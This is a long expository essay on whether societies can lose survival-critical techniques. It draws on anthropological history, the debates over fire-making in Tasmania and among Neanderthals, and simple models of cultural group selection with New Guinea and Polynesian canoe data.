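# Can a society lose a technique that its survival depends on?

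## The claim that essential techniques cannot be lost

An essential technique is a practical skill that a particular population needs to survive, given where it lives and what alternatives it has. Farming is essential for most people today, and keeping the air breathable would be essential for people in a settlement on the Moon. Anthropologists and archaeologists have long disagreed about whether a society can lose such a technique, meaning that nobody in it can perform the technique any longer. A common answer is that this cannot happen, or cannot last, because a society that forgot the technique would fail and people who remembered it would take that society's place. The question is hard to settle from the record because a society that did lose an essential technique would seldom survive long enough for anyone to study it.

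### Terms

A technique is a practical skill together with the knowledge needed to carry it out, and people learn most of it from others. The English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor described an example in *Researches into the Early History of Mankind* (1865, second edition 1870). People in Tahiti and some other Pacific islands fermented breadfruit into a sour paste, called *mahi* in Tahiti, which they could store and eat when the fruit was out of season. A child who picked up the method by watching and helping an aunt was engaged in social learning, which also includes copying and deliberate teaching. An island would have lost the technique once nobody there could make the paste, even if old people still remembered its taste.

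The remaining terms, cultural selection and cultural group selection, describe why practices spread or vanish. If only some households on an island made the paste, they would eat better in the lean months. Their neighbours would either see this and copy them, or go hungry and raise fewer children. Cultural selection is the spread of a practice because of its effects, as happens in both cases. Cultural group selection occurs when whole groups do better or worse according to their practices. Among many islands, those with the paste would keep their people alive through bad years and send out canoes to found new communities, while those without it would slowly empty.

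Cultural drift is change by chance. If only three people on a small island know how to make the paste and all three drown in the same storm, the technique is lost, however useful it was. Drift is strongest in small groups, for the same reason that ten coin tosses come out lopsided more often than ten thousand.

### The argument and its two conclusions

Call a community that survives or fails as a unit a settlement, and let T be some technique. The case for thinking T safe has four steps:

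1. Without T, people in this place cannot survive.
2. A settlement that forgets T therefore fails: its people die or leave.
3. People who kept T take its place.
4. So T persists.

Part of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to understand why T matters. Even if the settlers in step 3 think the technique is a tedious custom of their grandparents, it will persist.

Some of the steps are less secure than others. Step 1 depends on the place and what else is available there. Stored breadfruit might be essential on an island with nothing else to eat between harvests, but only a convenience on an island with yams and good fishing. Step 2 can fail harmlessly, if a settlement in trouble relearns T from a neighbour before it collapses. Step 3 assumes the most, because it requires at least one other settlement that still has T, is near enough to reach the vacated land, and is willing to live there.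 Steps 1 and 2 don't establish that such a settlement exists. If there was only ever one settlement, or if every settlement forgot T in the same decade, the land stays empty.

"T persists" can mean either that T survives somewhere or that a given society will not lose it. The three premises, if true, support the first claim but give almost no support to the second, because step 2 starts from a settlement that has already forgotten T. The share of settlements that know T is kept up by the failure of those that forget it, so the argument requires some settlements to lose T. Similarly, lethal mutations stay rare in a population because the individuals who carry them die.

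An essential technique can be almost certain to survive somewhere even when any one settlement has a substantial chance of losing it. Suppose each of a hundred settlements has a one per cent chance of forgetting the technique in any generation, independently of the others. After fifty generations, about sixty settlements should still have it (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), even if nobody resettles the land of those that failed. The chance that all hundred have lost it is practically nil, although each settlement had roughly a two in five chance of losing it.

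Concluding that a given society is safe takes more evidence, and the obvious source is its track record. If a society has kept T going for a thousand years, that is evidence that it teaches T reliably, at least under the conditions of the past. But this evidence is subject to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging how often something fails from the cases that did not fail. Every society that still has T has a similar record, including any that will lose it next year. The record of essential techniques is unusually exposed to this bias because the societies that lost them are no longer there to be counted.

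### Early statements

The anthropologists who first held that important arts do not vanish reached the same conclusion as the four-step argument, but they did not use its steps. Most of them believed that mankind generally progresses, and they ranked living peoples on a scale from "savagery" to "civilization", a scheme that later anthropologists abandoned.

Tylor made this claim about fire-making while examining travellers' reports of peoples without fire, several of which proved unreliable when he checked them against other evidence. He held that fire-making was an art that "once learnt, could hardly be lost", so a people without it must never have had it. A trustworthy report of such a people, he wrote, would be of the highest interest, because it would show how great a step the fire-making peoples had taken.

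His general rule was more careful than that remark. He thought that arts belonging to a particular state of society, such as fine Chinese enamel or Egyptian masonry, were local and unstable. He thought that arts of daily life do not readily disappear unless violent interference suppresses them, a better invention replaces them, or a change in people's way of life makes them unnecessary or very difficult. He told of herding peoples north of the Caspian who had lost their cattle and become fishermen, and who now listened with wonder to old men's stories of the steppe. He most wanted to know how far a people could lose its simple arts with nothing better replacing them, but he admitted that this was "very hard to get".

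One of his cases bears on step 3. The Spaniards conquered two nations of skilled irrigators, the Moors of Andalusia and the Peruvians, and for the most part let their watercourses go to ruin, so that large areas of garden became parched land again. The Spaniards later built extensive irrigation works in Mexico, but when part of that territory passed to the United States, the new settlers neglected those works in turn. Here the people who took over the land were worse than those they displaced at the technique that kept it fertile. They had won by force, and presumably they could feed themselves in other ways. The people who replace a society are those able to move in, and they need not be the ones who kept T.

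John Wesley Powell, director of the United States Bureau of Ethnology, went further than Tylor. In *From Barbarism to Civilization*, Powell (1888) declared that retrogression in culture "is rarely, perhaps never, exhibited on any large scale". He claimed that mankind had never lost a real industrial advance, and that no thorough study of any "race or tribe" had ever discovered an extended loss of culture. He did not separate the survival of a technique somewhere in the world from its survival in a particular society. He thought that people acquire culture in an effort to better their conditions, and so would hardly go backwards, an argument that had little to do with the failure of settlements.

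Powell knew of apparent counterexamples. North American tribes had been highly skilled at making stone arrowheads, and the skill decayed once they had iron ones. He counted this as an advance because the new art was better than the old. He conceded that an invention sometimes comes too early and people relapse for a time, but said that in such cases the advance had not been "thoroughly accomplished". These two allowances make it difficult to say what would count as a genuine loss, since any skill that disappeared could be described as either replaced or never fully established.

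The same confidence lasted into the twentieth century. The American anthropologist Clark Wissler held that culture grows by accumulation, and wrote in *Man and Culture* (1923) that "little of importance is ever lost". Two years later Diamond Jenness used the idea to date an archaeological find. In *A New Eskimo Culture in Hudson Bay* (1925) he described the Dorset, a people of the eastern North American Arctic who gouged holes in bone and antler where other Arctic peoples drilled them. Jenness reasoned that nobody who had known the bow drill, a drill spun by the string of a small bow, would have forgotten it, so gouging must be older than drilling. This was one of his grounds for thinking the Dorset culture old. He was right about its age, but his inference was bad. Archaeologists have since established that the people who lived in the region before the Dorset had drills.

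Jenness's mistake shows how the belief could keep people from seeing evidence against it. Anyone who assumes that useful arts are never forgotten will read each absence as a sign that the art had not yet arrived, and so will never find a loss. Tylor reasoned this way about breadfruit paste. Because the Hawaiians knew nothing of it until the English brought it from Tahiti, he supposed that it was invented after their ancestors split from those of the Tahitians. He may have been right, but the Hawaiians would have been just as ignorant of the paste if their ancestors had known it and stopped making it, a possibility Tylor did not raise.

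### Three kinds of forgetting

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all losses alike. In *The Archaeology of Forgetting, and the Dorset*, the archaeologist Donald Holly (2024) distinguishes passive, unintentional and intentional forgetting, and applies these categories to the Dorset, who lacked the dogs, bows and drills of earlier people in the region.

Passive forgetting is a more or less accepted result of change. The hunters of Ice Age Europe must have known the sounds and tempers of mammoths in great detail and taught their children to read them. Once the mammoths were gone, they had no reason to keep teaching this. Powell's stone arrowheads and most of Tylor's exceptions are also examples of passive forgetting. In such cases, step 1 of the argument is no longer true. The technique may once have been essential, but the need for it disappeared before the knowledge did, and the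 loss does no harm unless the need returns.

Unintentional forgetting typically happens when the few people who hold a body of knowledge die before passing it on. The community needs the technique as much as before, so steps 2 and 3 apply most directly to this kind of loss. The loss is not always pure bad luck, because a community that lets only a few men learn a craft, or keeps its methods secret, has made a choice that can allow a single accident, such as a boat capsizing, to end the craft permanently.

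Intentional forgetting is the deliberate erasure of one's own knowledge or somebody else's. The Spanish burned books in the Americas and killed Aztec priests, and Indonesians who converted to Islam gave up raising pigs. Tylor doubted that people often renounce useful techniques voluntarily. He mentioned an Indian orator who urged his brethren to throw away flint and steel and return to fire-sticks, and a Chinese sage who wanted to replace writing with knotted cords, but remarked that such things "are rather talked of than done". A community that did give up an essential technique on principle would go hungry just as surely as one that lost it by accident. It would probably be slower to ask its neighbours for lessons, though, and so less able to save itself that way.

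### Rivers and the canoe

W. H. R. Rivers, a British anthropologist who had worked in Melanesia, argued in *The Disappearance of Useful Arts* (1912) that societies can lose even arts that seem almost essential to life. In parts of Melanesia, including the Torres Islands, certain kinds of canoe disappeared after the few craftsmen who could build them died, and people managed without them. Rivers wrote that the civilized person, with a head full of utilitarian ideas, "finds it difficult to understand the disappearance of useful arts", especially those that seem almost essential.

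Rivers also saw that the belief that essential techniques cannot be lost affected how some of his contemporaries reasoned. They could not see how anyone had reached Tasmania and certain other islands in the poor boats that the inhabitants used in historic times, so they concluded that the first settlers had walked there or that people had always lived there. They did not consider that the settlers might have come in better boats and that their descendants had stopped making them.

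Selection among groups can preserve some useful techniques, but not all. Suppose that some islanders fight with bows and that their neighbours have given up the bow for the club. If the bow is only slightly better, the neighbours lose little. If wars are rare or half-hearted, even a large advantage seldom determines which group survives. Selection therefore preserves a technique only when lacking it harms a group severely, and often enough to affect which groups survive.

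The loss of the canoe is a harder case for the claim that essential techniques cannot be lost, because few techniques seem more necessary to people on small islands. A defender of the four-step argument can reply that the islanders survived, so the canoe cannot have been essential and the argument never covered it. The reply is reasonable up to a point, but it is open to the same objection as Powell's allowances. If survival after a loss always proves that the technique was inessential, no living society could ever be a counterexample, and the claim becomes true by definition. To be a claim about the world, it needs some way of judging in advance, from the place and the alternatives, what people there cannot live without. Most people making that judgement for a small Pacific island would have put the canoe near the top of the list.

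## What makes a technique essential: the case of fire

Whether people can live without a technique is hard to judge in advance, because it depends on the place, the season, the number of people and the alternatives they have. A family stranded without fire on a tropical coast would eat badly, but in a northern winter it might freeze within days unless it had thick furs and a good shelter.

### Three grades of need

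One way to make this precise is to ask how many people a place could support without the technique. Let N be the number who live there now. Let K be the number who could get through the worst season if nobody knew the technique and everyone made the best use of the available substitutes. Let M be the size of the smallest group that can keep itself going, with enough adults to find food and raise children. Then the technique is:

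- needed for anyone to live there, if K is smaller than M;
- needed for present numbers to live there, if K is at least M but smaller than N;
- merely useful, if K is N or more.

Suppose 500 people live in a valley and cook their food, and a group of fewer than 25 would die out. If the valley's food could feed 600 people through the winter when eaten raw, cooking is merely useful. If it could feed only 200, then without cooking 300 people would have to leave or die. If it could feed only ten, the valley would end up empty, because ten people are too few for the group to survive.

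A technique needed for present numbers is essential to the current population, but if it is lost, the settlement shrinks rather than leaving the empty land that the four-step argument relies on. After some terrible years, 200 people are left in the valley, still unable to cook but now able to manage without cooking. Newcomers who cook could feed more people from the same land and might eventually push the survivors out, but they would have to take the valley from people living in it. So a society can survive the loss of a technique on which most of its members' lives depended. For the world as a whole, farming is needed only for present numbers, since people lived without it for most of the human past.

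How essential a technique is can also change while the valley stays the same. If an epidemic kills 350 of the 500 people while everyone still knows how to cook, the remaining 150 can later forget how and still survive.

### The circularity objection

As the canoe showed, the argument becomes circular if its defenders define an essential technique as one that no society has survived losing. The way out is to estimate K from physical facts, without looking at who survived. Take a forager who has to feed herself and one child or old person through the winter. The figures here are invented, but an observer could measure real ones:

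| | With fire | Without fire |
|---|---|---|
| Usable energy from a day's food | 4,600 kcal | 3,200 kcal |
| Energy two people need in a day | 4,400 kcal | 5,200 kcal |
| Balance | +200 kcal | −2,000 kcal |

Without fire she gets less energy from the same food, and both people burn more to stay warm, so the valley's people cannot live without fire at their present numbers. A smaller population might survive, depending on how much more food each forager could bring in with fewer people competing for it. Twice as much would be enough for a small population, but nobody would survive if a forager could never bring in more than 4,800 kilocalories of raw food.

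Unlike the circular definition, an estimate of this kind could turn out to be wrong. If people are living in good health without the technique where the calculation predicts they would die, either the calculation has left something out or the technique was never essential. If excavators find that a technique disappeared from a valley shortly before the people did, they can count it as a possible loss of an essential technique, even though the society did not survive.

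Substitutes make it hard to judge whether a society could survive without a technique. An outsider may miss a substitute that people used, and someone trying to explain away a counterexample can usually find one. A reasonable rule is to count a substitute only if there is evidence that people used it, other than their survival.

### Having fire without being able to make it

The calculation shows at most that people in the valley need fire, not that any of them needs to know how to light one. A fire gives the same warmth however it started, so they can take a burning branch from a lightning strike, keep it alight, carry it from camp to camp, and borrow a new one from their neighbours if it goes out.

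*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) describes human fire use as developing over more than a million years, from harvesting natural fire to keeping it and finally to making it. If this is right, people had the benefits of fire long before anyone could make it at will. Keeping fire remained common afterwards. Many recent hunter-gatherer groups preferred to preserve a fire and carry it with them even though they could have made a new one. Some groups did not know how to make fire, and in others only a few people knew.

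Davis and colleagues point out that wildfires are often seasonal and unpredictable, particularly in the middle latitudes, and that tending and transporting fire takes people away from hunting and gathering. A sudden downpour could put out even a well-tended fire. The Past's *Blazing a trail* notes that lightning in places like Britain usually comes with heavy rain. Lightning is therefore a poor substitute for fire-making in many of the places where people most need warmth.

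Neighbours are a much more reliable source of fire than lightning. Suppose that a band's fire goes out once a year and that fetching a new one takes two days, so the band is without fire about 0.5% of the time. If it has four neighbouring bands within reach, each with the same record, and their fires fail independently, the chance that all four are out when it needs one is about one in a billion (0.0055^4). This is too optimistic, because a week of rain that soaks one camp will probably soak the next. Still, a band with no neighbours would be much worse off. On these figures, it would lose its fire within about a year and have to wait for lightning. Knowing how to make fire could therefore be essential to an isolated band but only useful to a band of the same size, in the same country, that has neighbours.

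### Reports of peoples who could not make fire

Tylor distrusted travellers' stories of peoples without fire. The later reports about fire-making mostly concern peoples who used fire every day, and some come from anthropologists who lived with the people they described.

The best evidence of an actual loss comes from the Sirionó of lowland Bolivia. Allan Holmberg, who lived among them in the early 1940s, called fire-making a lost art. Older people told him that their people had once made fire by twirling a stick between the hands, but he never saw anyone do it, and they carried burning brands from camp to camp. Holmberg could have missed fire-making if people did it only rarely. Without the older people's testimony, his observations would fit equally well with the Sirionó never having had the skill.

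Allyn Stearman reported the same absence among the Yuquí, also in Bolivia, and Loretta Cormier among the Guajá of Brazil. Both anthropologists had direct experience of these peoples, so their reports deserve a good deal of weight. But they worked there after outsiders had made contact, and for earlier times they relied largely on what people remembered. The idea that these groups' ancestors once made fire is an inference. Disease, violence and displacement had broken up many Amazonian societies, and several anthropologists attribute the absence of fire-making, the abandonment of farming and the loss of musical instruments to this collapse. The explanation is plausible, although nobody recorded the skill disappearing.

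A. R. Radcliffe-Brown reported that the Andaman Islanders, in the Bay of Bengal, had no method of making fire. He worked there in the first decade of the twentieth century, after about fifty years of British settlement and severe epidemics, so he too was partly reconstructing an earlier way of life. His report is reasonable evidence that the islanders he knew could not make fire, but it does not show that their ancestors had known how.

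The writer Kevin Duffy's report on the Mbuti of the Congo forest is the least useful for judging loss. The Mbuti live in many scattered bands, so a general statement about them is hard to check. They also have long-standing ties with farming villages, where they can get fire whenever they need it.

All these peoples had fire, and none is known to have failed because they could not make it. Their cases show why it is a mistake to call fire-making essential without checking whether people could keep embers burning or get fire from neighbours. Even if every report is correct, however, the reports do not show that people can live without fire.

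### Tasmania

The longest argument about lost fire-making concerns the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, whom rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. In 1977 the archaeologist Rhys Jones asserted that they had lost the ability to make fire. Rebe Taylor, in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* (2008), points out that Jones had no archaeological evidence for this. He did have evidence that they had stopped eating scale fish, because fish remains were missing from the later rubbish heaps, but fire-making leaves much less behind. Taylor sees no archaeological evidence that could reasonably settle the question, apart from possible traces on stones that people may have used as striking flints. The only other evidence is a small number of ambiguous historical sources.

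One of these is the journal of George Augustus Robinson, a colonial official who travelled with Aboriginal Tasmanians around 1830. *The Role of History in Returning Fire to Country (TWWHA)*, a presentation on the evidence for Aboriginal burning in the Tasmanian wilderness, reproduces a passage in which Robinson notices that a chief always carries a lighted torch. He asked what people did when their fire went out. They told him that if rain put it out, they had to eat their kangaroo raw and walk about looking for another group to get fire from. The other group "must give fire and sometimes they would fight afterwards."

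This sounds like a description of people who could not make fire, but it is not conclusive. They were speaking of fires lost to rain, when tinder and sticks would be wet, so even people who could light a fire on a dry day might well have done the same. Elsewhere in the journal, Robinson wrote that Tasmanians struck sparks with a stone tool. The journal's editor, N. J. B. Plomley, rejected this in a footnote as an error, perhaps due to Robinson's inexperience or a misunderstanding.

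Later testimony is no clearer. Between 1908 and 1910 the English geologist Ernest Westlake interviewed descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians and settlers who had known or heard about them. A Mrs Elmer said that Aboriginal people had told her they made fire by rubbing two sticks together. George Davis had never seen this, but had always heard that they carried two sticks. A Mrs Smith reported that when Aboriginal people were asked about their fires, "they said they never let it go out". Others had never heard how the Tasmanians made fire. Plomley concluded from these interviews, in *The Westlake Papers*, that the question "cannot be settled". He warned that Westlake's informants often mixed up Tasmanian and mainland customs, partly because some of the women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands had come from the mainland.

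A more specific handwritten account, from 1887, describes a man rubbing a stick up and down in a crack until the dust smoked and caught fire. But the story had passed through several people over several decades, and the man could have learned the method from outsiders.

The ethnobotanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that this patchy record does not establish that the Tasmanians were unable to make fire. Taylor thought it much more likely that they could, though she admitted that this was not certain. She attributes the spread of the opposite view largely to the popularity of Jones's writing and of *The Last Tasmanian*, a film he narrated. That explains why so many people believed him, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. The evidence seems too weak for a confident answer, and is certainly too weak to make Tasmania the standard example of a society that forgot how to make fire.

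The evidence for keeping and borrowing fire is much better. Several of Westlake's informants agreed that people carried fire with them, and one named blackwood as the best wood for keeping a fire smouldering. Before colonisation the island had perhaps sixty clans, typically of forty or fifty people. People were obliged to give fire even to those they might fight afterwards, so with that many hearths, fire could easily last on the island whether or not anyone could make it. Keeping and borrowing fire passes the test for a substitute set out above, because Robinson recorded people describing the practice. Tasmanians did not lose the use of fire either. Aboriginal Heritage Tasmania's *Aboriginal Cultural Burning* notes that Tasmanian Aboriginal people still manage land with it.

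### Neanderthals

Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, may even have survived in a cold climate without fire. Dennis Sandgathe, Harold Dibble and their colleagues excavated two well-layered sites in south-western France and found that Neanderthals had occupied them for long periods with little or no sign of fire, including during some of the harshest periods of the ice age. The excavators considered whether the traces had decayed, whether they had dug in the wrong spots, and whether people had used the sites for purposes that needed no fire, but judged these explanations insufficient. They argue that these Neanderthals used fire when they could get it but did not know how to make it. Lightning is less common in cold periods, so fire would have been hardest to get when they most needed warmth.

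If this is right, people could live in ice-age France without fire, though fire may still have affected how many could. The Neanderthals would have had to rely on hides, shelter and food they could eat raw. A calculation showing that nobody could survive there without fire would then have to be wrong, most likely in its assumptions about clothing or food.

Other archaeologists read the European record differently. According to Hawks's *Did humans colonize the northern latitudes without fire?*, Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa reviewed many sites and concluded that Neanderthals controlled fire about as well as the modern humans who came after them. More direct evidence of fire-making comes from a few dozen handaxes from several French Neanderthal sites, dating to around 50,000 years ago. Andrew Sorensen and colleagues found that the wear on these handaxes matched the wear on experimental tools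 they had struck against pyrite, an iron mineral that gives off sparks.

The handaxes are hard to reconcile with the idea that no Neanderthal could make fire. They fit more easily with the French layers, because some groups may have had the skill while others lacked it. People who could make fire may also have lit fewer fires in cold periods, when trees were scarce and fuel took more effort to collect. In that case the layers show how often people used fire but provide little evidence about whether they could make it.

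### Barnham

Until recently, those handaxes were the main direct evidence that anyone before modern humans had made fire. In December 2025, Davis and colleagues reported much older evidence from Barnham in Suffolk, England. People there, probably early Neanderthals, lived beside a small pond more than 400,000 years ago.

The excavators first had to show that people had kept a fire there. They found a patch of reddened silt about half a metre across and four heat-shattered handaxes nearby. Some of the sediment had reached more than 750 °C. To find out whether a single wildfire could have done this, they heated similar sediment in the laboratory and compared the magnetic minerals that formed with those in the patch. The closest match came after twelve or more heatings of four hours each, which suggests that people lit fires repeatedly in the same place. Chemical residues from burning in the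 patch also support this, because they did not follow the pattern left by wildfires in the region.

A hearth shows only that people used fire. The case that they could make it depends on two small fragments of pyrite, a mineral that people in later times struck against flint to light tinder. Pyrite is rare around Barnham. The team had records of more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region, over 33,000 of them from the Barnham area, and none was pyrite. They concluded that somebody had brought the pyrite from elsewhere to make fire.

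This argument is good, but less direct than the one from the worn handaxes. It relies on where the fragments lay and how rare the mineral was, and one of the two fragments came from the surface of the ancient soil and may have moved. Even so, it is hard to think of another reason people would have brought pyrite to a place where they kept lighting fires.

Barnham also shows that the ash from a fire can disappear. The site had no ash and hardly any charcoal, which the excavators put down to wind and rain, and acidic conditions had dissolved any burnt bone. Heated flint lasts much better, and 76 per cent of the stone artefacts around the hearth showed signs of heating. The case for an absence of fire in the French layers is therefore strongest where burnt flint is missing as well as ash.

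About 350,000 years separate the Barnham pyrite from the French handaxes. Fire-making may have passed from teacher to pupil throughout that time, or different groups may have lost and reinvented it more than once. Archaeologists cannot yet tell which happened, because so few sites preserve direct evidence of the skill.

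## How the failure of settlements preserves a technique, and how strongly

Groups in Ice Age Europe may have lost fire-making many times without the skill disappearing from the region, if groups without it tended to fail and groups that still had it moved onto their land. How well this preserves a technique depends on how often settlements forget it and how much worse they fare afterwards.

### A balance between forgetting and failing

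In a simple model, a large number of settlements all start with a technique T. In each generation, a share u of the settlements that have T lose it. Each settlement without T then faces a risk s of failing, on top of the risks that all settlements face. Finally, the surviving settlements with and without T refound the empty sites in proportion to their numbers, and a new settlement has T only if its founders did.

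Let L be the share of settlements without T after a generation's forgetting but before any have failed. Failures remove a fraction sL of all settlements. Refounding makes up the number again, so the share with T rises from 1 − L to (1 − L)/(1 − sL). Forgetting in the next generation then multiplies that share by 1 − u. The share holds steady when the gain cancels the loss:

(1 − u)/(1 − sL) = 1, which gives L = u/s.

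Put less formally, a settlement without T lasts 1/s generations on average, so the share lacking T is the rate at which settlements forget multiplied by how long they linger afterwards. If settlements forget T at a rate of 2% per generation, the balance is:

| Extra risk of failing per generation (s) | Share of settlements lacking T |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
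| 2% or less | eventually all |

The last row follows because L cannot exceed 100%. If u is at least as large as s, settlements lose T faster than failure can remove the settlements without it, and T eventually disappears everywhere. This can take hundreds of generations. With u at 2% and s at 1%, about 22% of settlements would still have T after 100 generations, and about 0.3% after 500. Early in the decline, T would still be useful and widely used, so an observer would have no reason to expect its loss.

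A technique that everyone in a settlement needs to survive has an s close to 100%, so this kind of selection protects it well. A technique needed only to support the current population is less secure, because a settlement that forgets it may shrink without failing. Selection then depends on how much faster neighbouring settlements grow.

The share of settlements that must fail to preserve T does not depend on how harmful the loss is. At the balance, forgetting causes a share s × u/s = u of all settlements to fail in each generation. If u is 2%, two in every hundred settlements fail this way, whether s is 50% or 5%. When the harm is milder, each settlement that has lost T is less likely to fail, but there are more such settlements.

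### A single settlement

If there is only one settlement, nobody can refound it if it fails. If it has a 1% risk of forgetting T in each generation, the chance that it still has T after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, is 0.99^100, or 37%. This chance doesn't depend on s, because even if forgetting T is certain to be fatal, the settlement is no less likely to forget it unless people see the danger and act on it.

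To have a 95% chance of keeping T for 100 generations, the settlement would need to cut its risk of losing T to about 0.05% per generation, or one in 2,000. It would have to do this through how it teaches and practises T, because selection among settlements cannot lower the risk for any one of them.

### When the balance fails

The balance u/s is an average over many settlements. If there are only a few, all of them can lose T by chance. Suppose that a settlement fails as soon as it forgets T, that survivors refill the empty sites before the next generation, and that settlements forget T independently. T is then lost for good only if every settlement forgets it in the same generation. With u at 2%, the chance of that in any one generation is 2% for one settlement, 0.04% for two and 0.0008% for three, so even a few settlements are far safer than one.

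Different settlements' losses of T will often be correlated. An epidemic can kill the old people in every village along a coast, and a new religion can forbid the same practice in all of them. If such a common cause has a 0.1% chance per generation of making every settlement forget T, the chance that this happens within 100 generations is about 10%. Adding more settlements exposed to the same cause doesn't reduce this chance.

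The failure of settlements without T also protects T less when it is slow. A settlement that lasts twenty generations without T occupies land that people with T could have used. During that time its neighbours may forget T as well, and it may send out founders who never learned it. A technique needed only in rare disasters is especially vulnerable to being lost this way.

The model also assumes step 3 of the original argument, since in it people who kept T refound the empty sites. Even where such people live near enough to do this, they may have too few children to send, or conquerors who neglect T may move in instead, as happened in Andalusia.

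### What a failed settlement takes with it

A settlement that fails because it forgot T also loses everything else it knew. Suppose a village has forgotten how to store food but is the only one in its region that knows how to treat a certain fever. When it fails, the region has one fewer village that cannot store food, but the treatment is lost too.

Premo and Kuhn (2010), in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, simulated a related process to test whether the frequent death of small groups could help explain why stone tools changed so little for hundreds of thousands of years. They placed 100 groups of 25 people on a grid. In each generation, every group had the same chance of dying out, and half the members of a randomly chosen neighbouring group moved into each gap. Children copied a random adult in their own group, and occasional copying mistakes were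 the only source of novelty.

The more often groups died out, the fewer variants the whole population had and the less change built up over time. When one group in ten died out each generation, total diversity was about as low as when no groups died out but everyone copied the most common variant in their group. Premo and Kuhn refilled every group to 25 people within a generation, so a smaller total population cannot explain the result. In reality, frequent extinctions would also reduce the number of people, which would probably make the effect stronger.

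The variants in this simulation made no difference to anyone's survival, so the result doesn't show that useful techniques disappear in the same way. A technique that helped its users might spread before the group that invented it died out, especially if groups learned from one another. Premo and Kuhn left out such learning, and they note that enough movement between groups might even reverse the effect. Still, a technique known to only one group is lost when that group dies out, however useful it is.

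More settlements fail when a way of life depends on more techniques. Suppose settlements need ten essential techniques and lose each at a rate of 1% per generation. At the balance, about 10% of settlements fail in each generation (1 − 0.99^10), which is as high as the extinction rate that did so much damage in Premo and Kuhn's simulation. The survivors have to refound all the failed settlements. If they grow too slowly to do so, the number of settlements falls, which weakens the protection that having many settlements provides.

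### How often groups fail: New Guinea

The best-known estimates of how often small societies fail come from New Guinea. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected them from anthropologists' reports for *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), and Peter Turchin gives their main figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, about 18% of clans disappeared in a generation of 25 years. Across the peoples with data, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%.

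These rates are high enough to preserve a technique if lacking it is the main reason that clans fail. With s at 16.7% and u at 2%, about 12% of clans would lack the technique at any time. But clans fail for many reasons, such as having too few men, losing an ally or bad luck in battle. If lacking the technique added only a tenth as much risk, s would be below 2% and the technique would disappear everywhere. The total rate of failure is therefore weak evidence of how well selection preserves any particular practice. That depends on how much more often clans without the practice failed, which these figures do not measure.

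Failure at these rates also spreads a new practice slowly. If clans without it failed at 16.7% per generation and clans with it never failed, it would take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10% of clans to 90%. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, call selection through the survival and growth of groups "relatively slow". They describe two other ways a successful group's practices can spread, neither of which requires a group to fail. People in less successful groups may copy the practices or move to the successful group.

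A clan typically failed when it lost a war to a neighbour, and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. They would have taken their skills with them, and far less knowledge was therefore lost than in Premo and Kuhn's simulation, where everyone in a failed group died. If they had forgotten a technique, they could learn it from their hosts, so the clan's breakup would preserve the technique even though most of its people lived.

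Turchin stresses that failure was common only among small groups such as clans. Whole language groups rarely disappeared, and New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages. He attributes this to mountains and dense forest, which kept wars small. If every clan that spoke a language lost a technique, perhaps because they shared a taboo against it, turnover among those clans would not restore it. Selection could restore it only if another people replaced them, which in New Guinea could take a very long time.

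### Polynesian canoes

Selection may be easier to detect in boats, since a bad boat can drown the people who know how to build it. The French philosopher Alain argued in 1908 that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats", because builders copy existing boats and nobody copies one that has sunk.

Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, tested this idea on the canoes of Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. They used a survey of Pacific canoes published in the 1930s to record which of 134 traits were present in each island group. They classed 96 traits as functional, such as how builders attached the outrigger (the float that steadies a narrow hull), and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell. They then calculated how much the canoes of each pair of island groups differed in each class of trait, assuming that faster change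 would have produced greater differences.

The island groups differed less in functional traits than in symbolic ones. To test whether chance could explain this, Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the traits 10,000 times. Only 56 shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one. They inferred that functional traits had changed more slowly, probably because crews with badly designed canoes caught fewer fish, failed to reach new islands or drowned. In some simulations of long voyages, the chance of death was as high as about 50%.

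The test gives reasonable evidence that people changed the working parts of their canoes less freely than the decoration, but much weaker evidence that deaths at sea were the reason. Builders who could see that an outrigger worked had every reason to leave it alone, and Rogers and Ehrlich grant that such choices could have produced the same pattern. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (2021) reports similar findings from other comparative studies, in which technology changed more slowly than traits tied to social life, but either explanation could account for those findings too. Even if losses at sea explain the pattern, they were losses of crews and canoes, and an island could lose many of both without failing as a settlement.

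Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, reanalysed the data after another researcher criticised the original result as ambiguous. They merged or dropped traits that made little sense as separate features of a canoe, which left 65, and compared 27 statistical models of which traits occur where. Some models used only ancestry and trade, meaning the canoes of the settlers' home region and of the islands they traded with. Others used only the environment, such as whether an island was a low atoll or a high volcanic island, and some used both.

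For all 65 traits together, models that combined ancestry with environment received 99% of the statistical support. None of the models explained decoration well. This fits the idea that practical needs constrained the working parts while decoration varied more freely, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 65 traits were decorative. Beheim and Bell did not try to establish whether selection had caused the pattern.

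They found that canoe traits tended to disappear after people settled high islands rich in resources. Hawaii had 24 of the 65 traits and New Zealand 23, compared with 34 in Fiji. In New Zealand, the trees were so large that a single dugout hull could be stable without an outrigger or a second hull, and both designs disappeared once people had stopped making regular long voyages. In the model's terms, s for the outrigger had dropped almost to zero. The outrigger may have kept people alive on the way to New Zealand, but people still stopped using it once they could do without it. However, the list of traits came from research on how designs spread across Polynesia, so it may leave out designs that people invented in Hawaii or New Zealand.

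### Islands that emptied

People also disappeared from some islands, and nobody replaced them for centuries or even thousands of years. The clearest case is Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. According to Diamond's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (1993), rising seas cut the island off about 8,500 years ago. It was large enough for perhaps 400 people, and game is still abundant there. Yet the most recent traces of people that the archaeologist Robin Sim dated are about 4,700 years old.

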